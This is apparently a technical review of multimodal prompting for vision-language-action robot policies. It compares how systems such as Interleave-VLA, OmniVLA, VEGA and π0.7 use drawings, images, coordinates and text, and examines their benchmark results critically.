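Steering raised progress in every case. The gain reflects help with movement as well as how well the marks conveyed the goal, because a person watching the robot can rescue it from a bad grasp. The single figure for runs without marks seems to count any of the three endings as valid. If so, the unsteered policies lost points for poor movements, not for choosing the wrong toaster, and much of the improvement came from help with movement.

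A more direct measure is whether the robot then moved in the direction the user had indicated, which it did in 97% to 100% of corrections, depending on the policy. This is good evidence that the robot followed the marks, but the test is lenient, since a movement to the left counts even if the bread misses the toaster.

The results don't separate the effect of drawn marks from that of words either, because Zou and colleagues did not report how the system performed with only drawings or only verbal directions. Users must often have given both at once, since drawings and verbal directions together outnumbered corrections in every test. For π0.5 and the right toaster, for example, an average run had 2.95 corrections, with 2.50 drawings and 2.50 verbal directions.

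The system was easy to learn. Six people who had never used it got a five-minute introduction, then each steered π0.5 through five runs of inserting bread into a toaster. Their runs progressed about as far as those of experienced users, who needed fewer corrections because they could anticipate failures.

Corrections can also become training data. Zou and colleagues retrained the policies on successful steered runs, after filtering out slow or jerky ones, and repeated this two or three times. For bread insertion, average corrections per run across the three policies fell from 2.60 to 0.47, and success rose by 21.3%. The original demonstrations for this version of the task all used the right-hand slot, so the goal was clear. The marks helped the policies carry out the task better but had little to do with resolving ambiguity.

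### A mark that contradicts the instruction

The published experiments with RT-Sketch, MolmoAct, MolmoB0T and RoboPrompt include no prompt in which a drawing contradicts the words. The RT-Sketch policy can't receive such a prompt. The training points in MolmoB0T lie on the object the instruction refers to. The three endings in the bread test shared the same text, so any mark that led to one of them was compatible with that text.

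The bowl test comes closest, but the drawn path overrode only the policy's default choice, not the user's words. The path sent MolmoAct to a different bowl from the one it had chosen by default, and "pick up the bowl" fits both. In the probability formula, the path outweighed the prior, while the likelihood of the words was the same for both bowls.

A clear instruction might still outweigh a mark strong enough to override the policy's habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the habit gives the clean bowl a probability of 0.8 and the dirty bowl 0.2, and that the user is nine times as likely to draw a path to the dirty bowl when they want that bowl as when they want the clean one. If the instruction favours neither bowl, the dirty bowl's probability rises to 0.69. If the instruction asks for the clean bowl and favours it by nine to one, the dirty bowl's probability is 0.20.

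A trained policy may not follow this calculation, and MolmoAct may favour the path. In its training images, the line starts at the gripper and shows where the gripper will go next, which predicts the next movement more precisely than a sentence that only identifies a bowl. Xie and Alanwar found that policies weight an instruction by how much it adds to the other inputs, which also suggests that MolmoAct would favour the path. With the line present, the words may have added little beyond the type of action, such as whether to grasp the bowl or push it.

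Running MolmoAct with a path and an empty instruction would be a first check on this. If the robot did as well as before, the words had contributed nothing in the bowl test, and the robot would probably also follow the path when the path and the words conflicted. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues included this condition. The comparison for DeicticVLA, which accepts a sentence, a click or both, is more complete, but its sentences and clicks always referred to the same object.

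RoboPrompt might produce a different result. Suppose the instruction asks for bread in the pot, the policy has learned to obey it, and the user draws a path to the toaster. The robot should head for the toaster while γ is low. As γ rises, the main policy regains control with its instruction unchanged, and the robot might turn back towards the pot unless it has already let go of the bread. The user might then have to draw the path again.

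MolmoAct's two bowls would suit a direct test of how a robot handles a conflict between the words and the drawn path. An experimenter could ask for the clean bowl, draw a path to the dirty one, and record which bowl the robot touched first, then swap the bowls and repeat. Counting first touches would keep failed grasps from affecting the result. The experimenter would also need runs with the path alone and with the words alone, because a robot that always ignores one of them can appear to have resolved the conflict.

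## Interleave-VLA: mixed prompts for large pretrained robot models

A picture of an object can come from anywhere, such as a shop's website, whereas a drawn path or a click refers to the scene in front of the robot. Pictures therefore suit requests for things the user can't easily describe. VIMA introduced sentences containing such pictures, but only for a fairly small policy in a simulator. In *Interleave-VLA*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) adapted two much larger policies, π0 and OpenVLA, to the same format and tried one on a real robot arm. They reported that with unfamiliar objects, this policy succeeded two to three times as often as the text-only version.

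### Adding pictures to a text-only VLA

π0 normally takes its instruction as text tokens. Fan and colleagues added two tokens to its vocabulary, one to mark where a picture begins and one to mark where it ends. The image encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens, which go between the two markers at the point where the noun would stand. An instruction to place "the blue spoon near microwave" into "silver pot on towel" becomes "Place {spoon} into {pot}". The rest of the network stays the same. VIMA used only one token per pictured object.

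The model underlying π0 had not been pretrained on sequences that mix images and text, so π0 had to learn the format from robot recordings. For OpenVLA, the team replaced the underlying model with InternVL2.5, which had been pretrained on such sequences. This makes the OpenVLA results harder to interpret, because the new model may have been better for reasons unrelated to pictures in the prompt.

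### One instruction through the pipeline

Robot recordings usually come with text instructions only. Interleave-VLA converted recordings from 11 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection from many laboratories, into 210,000 episodes whose instructions include object images. About 90% of the episodes come from RT-1, Bridge and BC-Z.

Given the instruction "Put eggplant on plate", the language model Qwen2.5 first picks out the objects, "eggplant" and "plate". OWLv2, a detector that can search for any named object, then looks for both in the camera frames and crops them. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, checks each crop. If it confirms the crop of the plate, that crop is used as is. If OWLv2 has missed the eggplant, Qwen2.5-VL marks a point on it, and another model, Segment Anything, outlines the object at that point. The two crops then replace the nouns in the instruction.

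Fan and colleagues report that the detector alone cropped the correct object 82.6% of the time, and that the checks raised this to 95.6%. If errors are independent, about 9% of prompts with two pictures still contain at least one wrong picture.

Any of the three steps could introduce an error. If the language model shortens "the blue spoon near microwave" to "spoon", the detector may crop a different spoon, and the crop will pass a check that tests only whether it shows a spoon. The policy then trains on a picture of one spoon and a demonstration with another. Enough examples like this would train the policy to rely less on the pictures.

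### Unfamiliar objects in simulation

The main simulated test used SIMPLER, which is designed to resemble real robot set-ups. π0 and Interleave-VLA trained on the same recordings of a WidowX arm, but π0 received text instructions and Interleave-VLA received mixed ones. On four familiar tasks, π0 averaged 69.2% and Interleave-VLA 71.0%. The gap was also about two points when the tablecloth, background or lighting changed.

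The gap was much larger with objects neither policy had trained on. Each scene contained distractors, such as a Coca-Cola can next to the Red Bull can.

| Target | Kind of object in training? | π0, text (%) | Interleave-VLA, pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Bull can | Yes | 0 | 35 |
| Tennis ball | Yes | 30 | 73 |
| Zucchini | Yes | 50 | 83 |
| Toy dinosaur | No | 24 | 39 |
| Tape measure | No | 1 | 53 |
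| Stapler | No | 38 | 70 |

The claim of a two- to threefold improvement is based on results with objects like these. With the changes of tablecloth, background and lighting included, the average rose from 39.7% to 63.4%, a factor of 1.6. All of these scores are somewhat inflated, because the team reported each policy's best checkpoint and performance varied a lot between checkpoints.

In this table, the average gain from pictures is 37 points for familiar kinds of object and 33 for new ones. Pictures could still be helping by identifying objects that the policy can't recognise by name, even though the gain is no larger for new kinds, because a policy can also fail to recognise the name of a familiar kind. π0 had trained on other cans but never succeeded with the Red Bull. Paper Notes' *Interleave-VLA*, a summary of the paper's 2026 version, attributes this to the model splitting "redbull"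 into "red" and "bull" and then going for the red Coca-Cola can. The instruction was clear to a person, so the picture made up for the policy's poor grasp of the word rather than resolving an ambiguity about what the user wanted.

The revised results in Paper Notes fit the prediction better. They also include a policy trained on mixed prompts but tested with text alone, which separates the benefit of mixed-prompt training from the benefit of having a picture in the test prompt.

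| Policy | Training prompts | Test prompts | New objects of familiar kinds (%) | New kinds of object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Text | Text | 26.0 | 19.3 |
| π0 | Mixed | Text | 35.8 | 20.9 |
| π0 | Mixed | Mixed | 53.8 | 57.3 |
| π0.5 | Text | Text | 50.9 | 41.8 |

For new kinds of object, training on mixed prompts added only 1.6 points, and putting pictures in the test prompt added another 36.4. For familiar kinds, the two gains were 9.8 and 18.0 points. The pictures therefore helped most with objects whose names the policy was least likely to have learned.

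The last row suggests that adding pictures to the prompt helps less when the text policy is better. With words alone, π0.5 came within three points of Interleave-VLA on new objects of familiar kinds, but it was about 15 points behind on new kinds. It also did worse than π0 on the familiar tasks. In the abstract of the 2026 version, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Fan and colleagues report a twofold overall improvement.

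How the team made the test prompts also favoured the pictures. The conversion pipeline cropped the pictures from the first camera frame of each run, so a prompt showed the exact tape measure on the table, from the same angle and in the same light. OWLv2 and Qwen2.5-VL had already identified the tape measure, while π0 had to identify it itself. A user who cropped the object by hand would give the policy the same help, but that is closer to pointing at the object than to showing a photograph of a similar one.

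The OpenVLA version was tested on seven VIMA-Bench tasks against a text-only policy, which received verbal descriptions in place of the pictures. With new objects, the text-only policy averaged 23.9% and Interleave-VLA 64.0%. Two of the tasks use pictures to show an arrangement or a stacking order, which the names of shapes and textures can't convey, and the text-only policy scored 3% and 0% on them. On the other five, the averages were 32.8% and 59.4%, an improvement by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2.7 across all seven.

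### Choosing the object and grasping it

The team recorded 20 demonstrations for each of six objects on a real FANUC arm and ran 12 trials per object, including trials on five new objects. Both policies had first trained on the Open X-Embodiment recordings, Interleave-VLA with pictures and π0 with text. The team recorded separately whether the robot handled the correct object and whether it completed the task.

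| Objects | Policy | Correct object | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six familiar | π0, text | 65 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| Six familiar | Interleave-VLA | 61 of 72 | 41 of 72 |
| Five new | π0, text | 23 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Five new | Interleave-VLA | 51 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

With new objects, Interleave-VLA completed the task about twice as often as π0, entirely because it chose the correct object more often. Once the robot had the correct object, π0 finished the task 74% of the time and Interleave-VLA 69%. With familiar objects, the pictures in the prompt did not improve the choice of object.

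The results for individual objects follow the same pattern, though 12 trials is a small number. Beans appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the earlier recordings. π0 picked them up in one trial out of 12, fewer than the four expected from a random choice among the three objects on the table. Interleave-VLA chose them every time and completed nine trials. Spoons did appear in the earlier recordings, and both policies completed nine trials with them.

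The converted dataset was essential. Without it, Interleave-VLA completed 9 of 132 trials, none of them with a new object.

### Sketches, crops and web images

Fan and colleagues also prompted the simulated policy with hand-drawn sketches, images from the internet and crops that a person made from the screen, without training it further. Each row of the table covers two prompts that differ only in which object the picture shows.

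| Picture in the prompt | Objects | Correct object (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn sketch | Eggplant / carrot | 90 / 86 | 58.3 / 48.8 |
| Sketch-style web image | Eggplant / carrot | 100 / 100 | 75.8 / 58.8 |
| Hand-drawn sketch | Green / yellow block | 100 / 100 | 71.7 / 80.8 |
| Web image | Green / yellow block | 96 / 100 | 70.0 / 73.3 |
| Hand-drawn sketch | Block / spoon | 100 / 100 | 69.6 / 76.3 |
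| Crop from the screen | Block / spoon | 100 / 100 | 75.5 / 71.7 |

The paper doesn't give the number of trials for this test, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. The policy's choice of object is still good evidence that it used the pictures. If both objects were on the table each time, a policy that ignored the picture would average about 50% across the pair.

The paper describes all three sources as absent from training, but this is clearly true only of the sketches. Crops were the normal training format, although these particular ones were new. Web images were probably in the training data too. Paper Notes lists random web images as part of the training method, and the main policy's average matches that of a policy trained on both web images and crops in a separate comparison. On familiar tasks, that mixed policy averaged 71.0%, compared with 67.5% for crops alone and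 59.2% for web images alone.

The objects were also familiar, since all of them appear in the four standard SIMPLER tasks. The test shows that the policy can recognise a drawing of something it already knows how to handle. It doesn't cover drawings of unfamiliar objects, though users might need drawings most for those.

In these prompts, a sketch only identifies an object. It shows one carrot, and the words "place" and "on the plate" specify what to do with it. The policy has to match the drawing's shape and colour to something on the table, but it can ignore where the carrot is on the page. With a goal sketch of a whole scene, like those for *RT-Sketch*, the policy has to match several objects and work out their intended positions from the drawing. A roughly drawn carrot may still be recognisable, but a rough layout would put the apple in the wrong place.

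No result shows that Interleave-VLA can follow a drawn arrangement. Even with clean, rendered pictures that it had trained on, it completed only 54% of VIMA-Bench's scene rearrangements, compared with 87% of the tasks that required putting one pictured object into another. An early version of the paper added three sketch tasks to VIMA-Bench, but the training for those tasks also used sketches.

### OE-VLA's four kinds of visual instruction

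*Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares object images with other visual prompts in a single policy, OE-VLA. Besides text, OE-VLA accepts object images in place of nouns, a photograph or drawing of a written instruction, a goal image, and a video demonstration of about four frames. Only the prompts with object images mix words and pictures as Interleave-VLA does. In the other three, the text is a fixed phrase such as "reach the goal state in", and the pictures specify the whole goal.

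Zhao and colleagues converted recordings from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark. To replace a noun with a picture, their program picked a random crop from a human-checked pool of pictures of that object. The picture therefore often came from a different recording, and the policy had to recognise the object from another view. Before the robot training, they also trained the underlying model to find something shown in one image in a second image.

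The policy trained in three simulated environments and was tested in a fourth. Each test consisted of five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number completed. In the harder version, the object images came from the web, the written instructions were in handwriting-style fonts on unusual backgrounds, and the goal images and videos came from other environments and camera angles. These are the scores for the seven-billion-parameter version:

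| Prompt | Standard version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.99 | not tested |
| Object images | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Written instruction in an image | 3.58 | 3.14 |
| Goal image | 3.26 | 1.25 |
| Video | 3.60 | 3.00 |

Web images of objects worked almost as well as crops from the simulator. This is stronger evidence than the Interleave-VLA results that a policy can use a picture of a similar object, because neither the object nor the view had to be the same. Goal images from other environments did far worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in a single image, but the policy scored 3.26 with a single image from the same environment. It probably struggled to transfer the arrangement from one scene to another.

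All four visual prompts beat text in the standard version, but this doesn't mean that they specify the goal better, because training included nearly four times as many visual instructions as text ones. The same model trained only on text scored 3.49 with text prompts, about the same as OE-VLA's average of 3.48 across the visual prompts. CALVIN's instructions are already clear, so a picture can remove little ambiguity.

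### Showing an object and pointing at it

Better recognition can't determine which of two identical objects an image refers to. In the kitchen with two identical oranges, a picture of an orange matches both, so "Put the apple near {orange}" is as ambiguous with the picture as with the word. Even a crop of the left orange matches the right one, unless it includes enough background to tell them apart.

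DeicticVLA, the 2026 policy that accepts clicks, handles this case. Yanagida and colleagues distinguish a reference image, which describes what the target looks like, from a pointing gesture, which selects a region of the current view. A click on the left orange selects that one, and software then tracks its outline as the camera image changes. The user can also click on a landmark and ask for "the tea next to this". But a click requires the object to be in view, so it can't replace a picture of something the robot has yet to find.

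### Longer prompts and slower training

A picture takes 256 tokens and a noun only a few, so replacing two nouns with pictures makes a prompt more than 500 tokens longer. Fan and colleagues report that training with these longer prompts requires more computation and that the policy often needs more steps to learn. They suggest compressing the picture tokens. Training on the WidowX recordings took about two days on four H100 graphics processors.

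Training on pictures can also make a policy worse at following text. OE-VLA scored 2.99 with text, half a task lower than the same model trained only on text, and the smaller version's score fell from 3.18 to 2.70. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a different balance of training data might reduce the loss. Interleave-VLA showed no such loss in the 2026 results. On familiar tasks with text prompts, the policy trained on mixed prompts scored 70.1%, compared with 68.1% for the text-only policy.

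Neither Fan and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested contradictory prompts. Interleave-VLA's format makes a conflict between an object's name and its picture less likely, because the picture replaces the name. A user could still write "Put the carrot {eggplant} on the plate", which names a carrot but shows an eggplant. The policy was trained on prompts with either a name or a picture in that position, so we can't tell from its training prompts which one it would follow.

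## OmniVLA: language, images and coordinates as navigation goals

*OmniVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2025) trains a navigation policy whose goal can be a position, a photograph, a sentence or a combination of these. In a combined prompt, each part can give different information. Coordinates can specify where a robot should go, and a sentence such as "keep on the grass" can specify how it should get there. A name and a picture of the same object give the same information, so one of them is often unnecessary. An unrelated policy, also called *OmniVLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), manipulates objects and adds sensors other than ordinary cameras.

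### Three kinds of goal

A position goal is a 2D pose: a point on the ground and a heading. According to the project page for *OmniVLA*, the robot used GPS to drive to positions 25 to 100 metres away. A goal image shows what the robot's camera should see on arrival, and works only for places up to about 3 metres away. For longer trips, a person first drives the robot along the route while it records one image per second. The robot then repeatedly finds the recorded image closest to its current position and takes the next one as its goal. The language prompts used in training included "move toward X", where X is an object.

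Earlier policies accepted fewer kinds of goal. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes two from 2023, ViNT and NoMaD. Engineers could adapt ViNT to a new kind of goal by replacing the part of the network that encoded goals. NoMaD used goal masking, which hides the destination, so that one policy could either explore freely or head for a particular place. OmniVLA applies masking to several kinds of goal at once.

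### How modality dropout works

OmniVLA's training data is 9,500 hours from 10 platforms and includes recordings from small robots, cars and people. Almost any recorded journey can supply position and image goals, because the place reached a little later can serve as the destination. Few journeys come with a language prompt. Many of the prompts come from LeLaN, a mixture of five datasets in which a vision-language model generated the prompts and a separate procedure generated movements towards the objects they named. Hirose and colleagues' released code draws four of every seven training examples from LeLaN, presumably because language is scarce elsewhere.

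Modality dropout, which MUTEX also used, lets one network learn from all these recordings. *FloVerse* (2026), which applies the same technique to a robot with a floor plan, gives the operation as

C_g = m ∘ (C_point, C_object, C_image).

Each C on the right encodes one kind of goal, and the random mask m keeps some of them and blanks out the others. With m = (1, 0, 1), for example, the policy receives the point and the image but not the name of the object. Three kinds of goal allow seven non-empty combinations.

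OmniVLA also uses a mask when it runs. If the user provides only coordinates, the mask covers the missing photograph and sentence, so the network receives a kind of input it was trained on. When the coordinates and the photograph are both unmasked, the policy can still ignore one of them without making a mistake, because they normally refer to the same place.

### VEGA: the same kinds of goal from ordinary video

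*VEGA* (Seneviratne, Abeysinghe and colleagues, 2026) adopts OmniVLA's three kinds of goal but builds on π0.5 rather than OpenVLA, which OmniVLA used. A pretrained image encoder, SigLIP, turns the camera image and any image goal into tokens. The language model processes text goals, and a small trainable network converts a pair of ground coordinates, (x, y), into the same kind of token. The part of the network that generates the path uses all of these tokens. VEGA's image goal is the region of the camera view that contains the target, so it works more like pointing at the target than like providing a photograph of the destination.

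VEGA was trained on 250 hours of first-person video, such as walking tours, with no robot demonstrations. For each frame, one model estimates the three-dimensional layout and another finds and labels the objects. Projecting an object onto the ground gives its position, so each object has three matching goals: a name, an image region and a pair of coordinates. A planner then computes an obstacle-free route to the object. This process produced about eight million goals.

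VEGA accepts several modalities but isn't trained to combine them, because each training example contains only one of the three forms. Combining these three goals would be largely redundant, since they all identify the same object.

### Tests with one kind of goal

Hirose and colleagues report that OmniVLA outperformed specialist policies for each of the three kinds of goal. Later tests by other teams were less favourable. Seneviratne and colleagues ran a four-legged robot 20 times with each kind of goal on a course with stationary obstacles. The table gives success rates in per cent.

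| Policy | Text | Image | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| TIC-VLA | 80 | not supported | not supported |
| NaVILA | 60 | not supported | not supported |
| VEGA | 100 | 100 | 80 |

With text, OmniVLA matched or beat the two text-only policies, so supporting three kinds of goal did not obviously hurt its performance with text. Its 20% success rate with images is much weaker. A run also failed if the robot touched an obstacle, so these scores depend on both understanding the goal and avoiding collisions. But Seneviratne and colleagues also saw some of the older policies take similar paths when the goal changed, which suggests that those policies made little use of the goal. With moving obstacles on the same course, OmniVLA never succeeded, while VEGA succeeded in 95% of runs.

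*Less Is More* (2026) compared OmniVLA with LiMo, a policy with 32 million parameters, with coordinates as the only goals. OmniVLA was competitive at avoiding collisions but reached the goal much less often. The paper suggests this is because OmniVLA learned to output eight waypoints at a time, even when the goal was closer than the eighth, and because most of its training data came from wheeled vehicles. As a result, it mostly drives forwards, and the goal mainly changes how it steers.

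### Where to go and how to get there

Hirose and colleagues tested coordinates and language together in ten environments. The coordinates gave the destination, and the language prompt described how the robot should behave on the way. The project page shows videos of these runs but gives no success rates for them.

Coordinates and a route instruction are the clearest case of complementary messages among the systems so far. Suppose a goal consists of a destination, d, and a route, r. The coordinates depend only on the destination, and the words only on the route. The earlier probability formula then separates into two parts:

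P(d, r | coordinates, words) ∝ P(d) P(coordinates | d) × P(r | d) P(words | r).

If a robot has four possible destinations with three routes to each, and all twelve combinations are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3.58 bits. Exact coordinates reduce it to 1.58 bits, because the three routes remain. A clear instruction about the route reduces it to 2 bits, because the four destinations remain. Together they leave no uncertainty. Adding a photograph of the destination to exact coordinates would still leave 1.58 bits, because the photograph would be redundant. MUTEX's combined prompts brought no gain and were closer to this redundant case, since each of its descriptions already identified the whole task.

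Seneviratne and colleagues trained one version of VEGA on routes planned around obstacles and another on straight lines to the same goals. The two versions covered 92% and 94% of the distance to the goal, but the collision rate was 1.2% for the version trained on planned routes and 14.8% for the one trained on straight lines. A policy that receives only a destination learns what kind of route to take from its training data, so a sentence about the route has to change that learned behavior as well as add information.

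OmniVLA may have had little practice following instructions about how to move. "Move toward X" specifies only a destination, and the team treated prompts that added such instructions as unfamiliar language. They fine-tuned a separate version on CAST, another navigation dataset, to test whether the policy could adapt to a new style of instruction. In *AsyncVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2026) report that a successor built on OmniVLA follows unfamiliar instructions about as well as OmniVLA does.

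To measure the benefit of the sentence, an experimenter would have to record both whether the robot arrived and whether it followed the instruction, then repeat the runs with coordinates alone. The repeat runs are needed because a robot that ignores "keep on the grass" will appear to obey it if the direct route already crosses a lawn. Suppose the robot stays on the grass in 60% of runs without the sentence and 75% with it. The sentence would account for only the 15-point difference. Arrival rates should also stay about the same, because a robot that obeys the sentence but stops halfway has failed to reach the coordinates.

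Published tests rarely compare single goals with combined ones. *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model* (2026) covers image, language and point goals over 150 episodes but evaluates each kind separately. *GemNav* (2026) does compare coordinates alone with coordinates and a goal image, on a course that required a detour. With coordinates alone, OmniVLA ended an average of 3.23 metres from the goal. With the image as well, its closest approach averaged 5.13 metres. The coordinates-only distance varied by about two metres across five trials, so this is only weak evidence that adding the image made OmniVLA perform worse. GemNav's own policy ended about 0.4 metres from the goal in both conditions, as expected when the image and the coordinates specify the same place.

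### When the grass doesn't reach the goal

The two messages are complementary only if some route satisfies both. Suppose the coordinates lie 40 metres ahead, across a paved path, and the user has said "keep on the grass". If the lawn continues around the end of the path, the robot can follow both messages by taking a longer route. If the path cuts the lawn in two, the robot can't follow both, which fits Hou and colleagues' definition of a prompt conflict.

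The right action then depends on why the user gave the instruction, which neither the coordinates nor the sentence specifies. A user who wanted a smoother ride would probably accept a short crossing, while one worried about cyclists on the path might prefer the robot to stop.

The conflict may also appear late, because OmniVLA plans only a short stretch ahead and the coordinates and the sentence can seem compatible until the robot reaches the pavement. The model outputs only movements, so it can't ask what to do. If the coordinates and the sentence both act mainly on the steering, as *Less Is More* suggests goals do, the robot might follow a compromise route along the edge of the path without ever crossing it, or it might ignore either the coordinates or the sentence entirely. The project page describes no run in which the destination and the instruction conflicted.

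The released code uses only the language prompt by default, but an operator can change a setting to use another kind of goal. Masking one prompt removes the conflict, along with any information that only that prompt contained. Little is lost when a photograph and coordinates describe the same place, but masking "keep on the grass" would remove the robot's only information about the route the user wanted.

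### Several navigation tasks in one instruction

A long instruction can also specify destinations and behaviour in words alone. *Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniNavBench, a simulated benchmark that tests whether policies can follow such instructions. The instructions interleave different tasks but contain no pictures. In one example, the robot must follow a man to a bedroom, go to the kitchen while avoiding a woman beside a table, find the microwave and report how many pots are next to it.

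The benchmark has 1,779 routes in 170 scenes. People recorded the routes by steering the robots by hand, because the usual shortest-path programs don't hesitate, look around or give way as people do. Each original instruction was reworded three times, for a total of 7,116 instructions. The tasks include following landmarks, finding objects, moving to coordinates and following people. The robot may also have to keep its distance from people or answer a question. The routes combine two tasks (39%), three (32%), or four or more (29%). The robots are wheeled, four-legged or humanoid.

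Sun and colleagues tested four existing policies without further training. OmniVLA was not among them; OmniNav, in the table, is a different policy. These are the results on the four-legged robot, in per cent:

| Policy | Stopped at final goal | Ever reached final goal | Tasks fully completed | Average progress per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTU3D | 0.0 | 11.8 | 1.0 | 31.0 |
| PoliFormer | 1.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
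| Uni-NaVid | 2.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 44.5 |
| OmniNav | 8.7 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 35.3 |

OmniNav had the highest success rate, 8.7% on one robot, and every other combination of policy and robot stayed below 2%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is moving from one task to the next, since the policies made some progress on individual tasks. They attribute this to training data in which each recording contains only one kind of task. Stopping at the right time was another problem, as Uni-NaVid reached the final goal in about a quarter of its runs but stopped there in only 2%.

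The success rate measures only whether the robot stopped within two metres of the final goal. OmniNav did so in 8.7% of runs, but on average it completed only 1.9% of the tasks in each instruction. At least three quarters of its successful runs must therefore have left part of the instruction undone. The success rate alone would not show this, nor would it show whether a robot told to "keep on the grass" had done so.

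The measure of keeping away from people also needs careful interpretation, because a robot that never gets near the people it should avoid scores well without following the instruction. PoliFormer did best of the four, spending 2.9% of the time within 1.2 metres of someone it was supposed to avoid, but it completed none of the tasks. OmniNav spent 3.4% of the time within that distance, compared with 18.5% for Uni-NaVid.

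Some of the failures had little to do with language, such as the humanoid's falls in roughly 60% to 80% of runs. Wording also affected the results. With shorter instructions, the four-legged robot running OmniNav stopped at the right place more often, raising its success rate from 8.7% to 13.7%, but it did less of what the user had asked for on the way, and its average progress per task fell from 35.3% to 26.9%.

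## π0.7: instructions combined with machine-generated goal images

With the long instructions in OmniNavBench, each policy had to determine when one task ended and the next began. π0.7, a VLA that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, can receive the current step as a separate part of its prompt, along with an image of how the scene should look after that step. The user doesn't have to supply this image. A second model generates it from the instruction and the camera images, so it isn't clear that the image adds any information about what the user wants.

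### The parts of the prompt

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the prompt with a vegetable-peeling task. The last column shows how often each part was left out during training.

| Part | Example | Left out in training |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | "peel vegetables" | Rate not reported |
| Step instruction | "pick up the peeler" | 30% of examples with subgoal images |
| Subgoal images | Up to three camera views | 75% |
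| Speed | 8,000 time steps | About 19% |
| Quality | 5 | About 19% |
| Mistake | False | About 19% |
| Control mode | Joint | Never |

The speed label is the length of the recording in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, 8,000 steps last 160 seconds. People scored the quality of recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the parts where the robot made a mistake, such as failing to grasp an object. The control mode determines whether the policy outputs positions for the joints or for the gripper. The program removed the speed, quality and mistake labels together 15% of the time and each one separately 5% of the time, so each was missing about 19% of the time.

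Only a quarter of the training examples include subgoal images, because these make the training problem much easier. Given an image of the near future, the policy only has to infer which movement leads there from the current camera image. In 7.5% of all examples, the policy receives subgoal images without a step instruction.

Some of the training pictures are real camera frames. A quarter of these show the end of the current step, and the rest show a random moment in the next four seconds. Others come from the drawing model, so that the policy learns to handle imperfect pictures. When one of these shows the wrong object, the policy still trains on it, paired with the correct instruction and movement. Like the wrong crops in Interleave-VLA's data, this would teach the policy to rely a little less on pictures. Ai and colleagues don't report how often the drawing model shows the wrong object.

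### Loading a sweet potato

Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes using the model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the team collected no demonstrations. With a single instruction for the whole task, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of it. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time. The team then trained a high-level policy on those spoken steps so that the robot could do the task without a coach.

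The high-level policy takes the camera images, the task and the earlier steps, and outputs the next step, such as "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand". A world model then generates images of how the scene should look at the end of that step, one for the front camera and one for each wrist camera. It receives the current camera images, the step instruction and the labels, but not the overall task. The team built it on BAGEL, a model that generates and edits images. It has 14 billion parameters, compared with about five billion for the policy, though the team calls it lightweight.

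The policy then chooses its movements using the text and the pictures together:

picture ~ p(picture | camera images, step, labels)

action ~ π(action | camera images, task, step, picture, labels, control mode),

where ~ means that the model samples from the distribution. The policy predicts 50 movements at a time, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the next prediction, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 movements a second. The world model makes new pictures whenever the step changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't.

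Each set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four H100 processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The policy uses the latest instruction and the latest pictures, so for about a second after the step changes it may have a new instruction and old pictures. For example, the instruction might be to pick up the sweet potato while the pictures still show only an open air fryer. Ai and colleagues don't report how this mismatch affects the robot.

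### Where the drawn pictures helped

The team ran π0.7 with and without the goal images to measure their effect. The paper shows most of these comparisons as bar charts, and its text gives only the direction of the differences.

| Test | Example | Effect of adding drawn pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual references | "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | Higher success |
| Short new tasks | Pressing a French press plunger | About the same |
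| New appliance tasks, with a coach | Toasting a bagel | More of the task completed |
| Dexterous task on an unfamiliar robot | Folding a shirt | More of the task completed |
| Reversing a familiar task | Moving food from the microwave to the fridge | Critical for success |

The unusual references, such as a request for the object the user would use to eat soup, were mostly clear to a person. The picture therefore made up for the policy's weaker understanding of language, much as a picture of the Red Bull can did for Interleave-VLA. π0.7 and its predecessors succeeded without pictures on simpler requests, such as "pick up the spoon".

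The team had no recordings of its two large UR5e industrial arms folding laundry. With generated goal images, the arms completed 85.6% of the shirt-folding task on average and succeeded in 80% of runs. Ten experienced operators who had never folded a shirt with these arms averaged 90.9% task completion and an 80.6% success rate over 30 runs. The 80.6% figure must contain an error or use a different count, because 24 successes in 30 runs would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%.

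Ai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the world model, which could show which grasps and cloth positions would suit the larger arms. The pictures helped the robot with how to fold the shirt, which the user had left to it, but did not make the user's goal any clearer.

π0.7 trained on some examples that had pictures but no step instruction, but none of the comparisons include this case. We therefore can't tell how much the policy still relied on the words once it had a picture.

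### Instructions that go against habit

Two of the tests created scene conflicts. In the training data, a robot clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In "Reverse Bussing", the team told the robot to do the opposite with 12 objects. It earned a point for each object it put in the requested container, so a robot that sorted them as in the training data would score zero. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6.

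The other test reversed a task in which robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave. The team had no recordings of robots moving food from the microwave to the fridge, and π0.7 needed the generated goal images to do well. The scoring is lenient, though, because opening and closing the two doors earns four of the six points, so a robot could score 67% without moving the plate.

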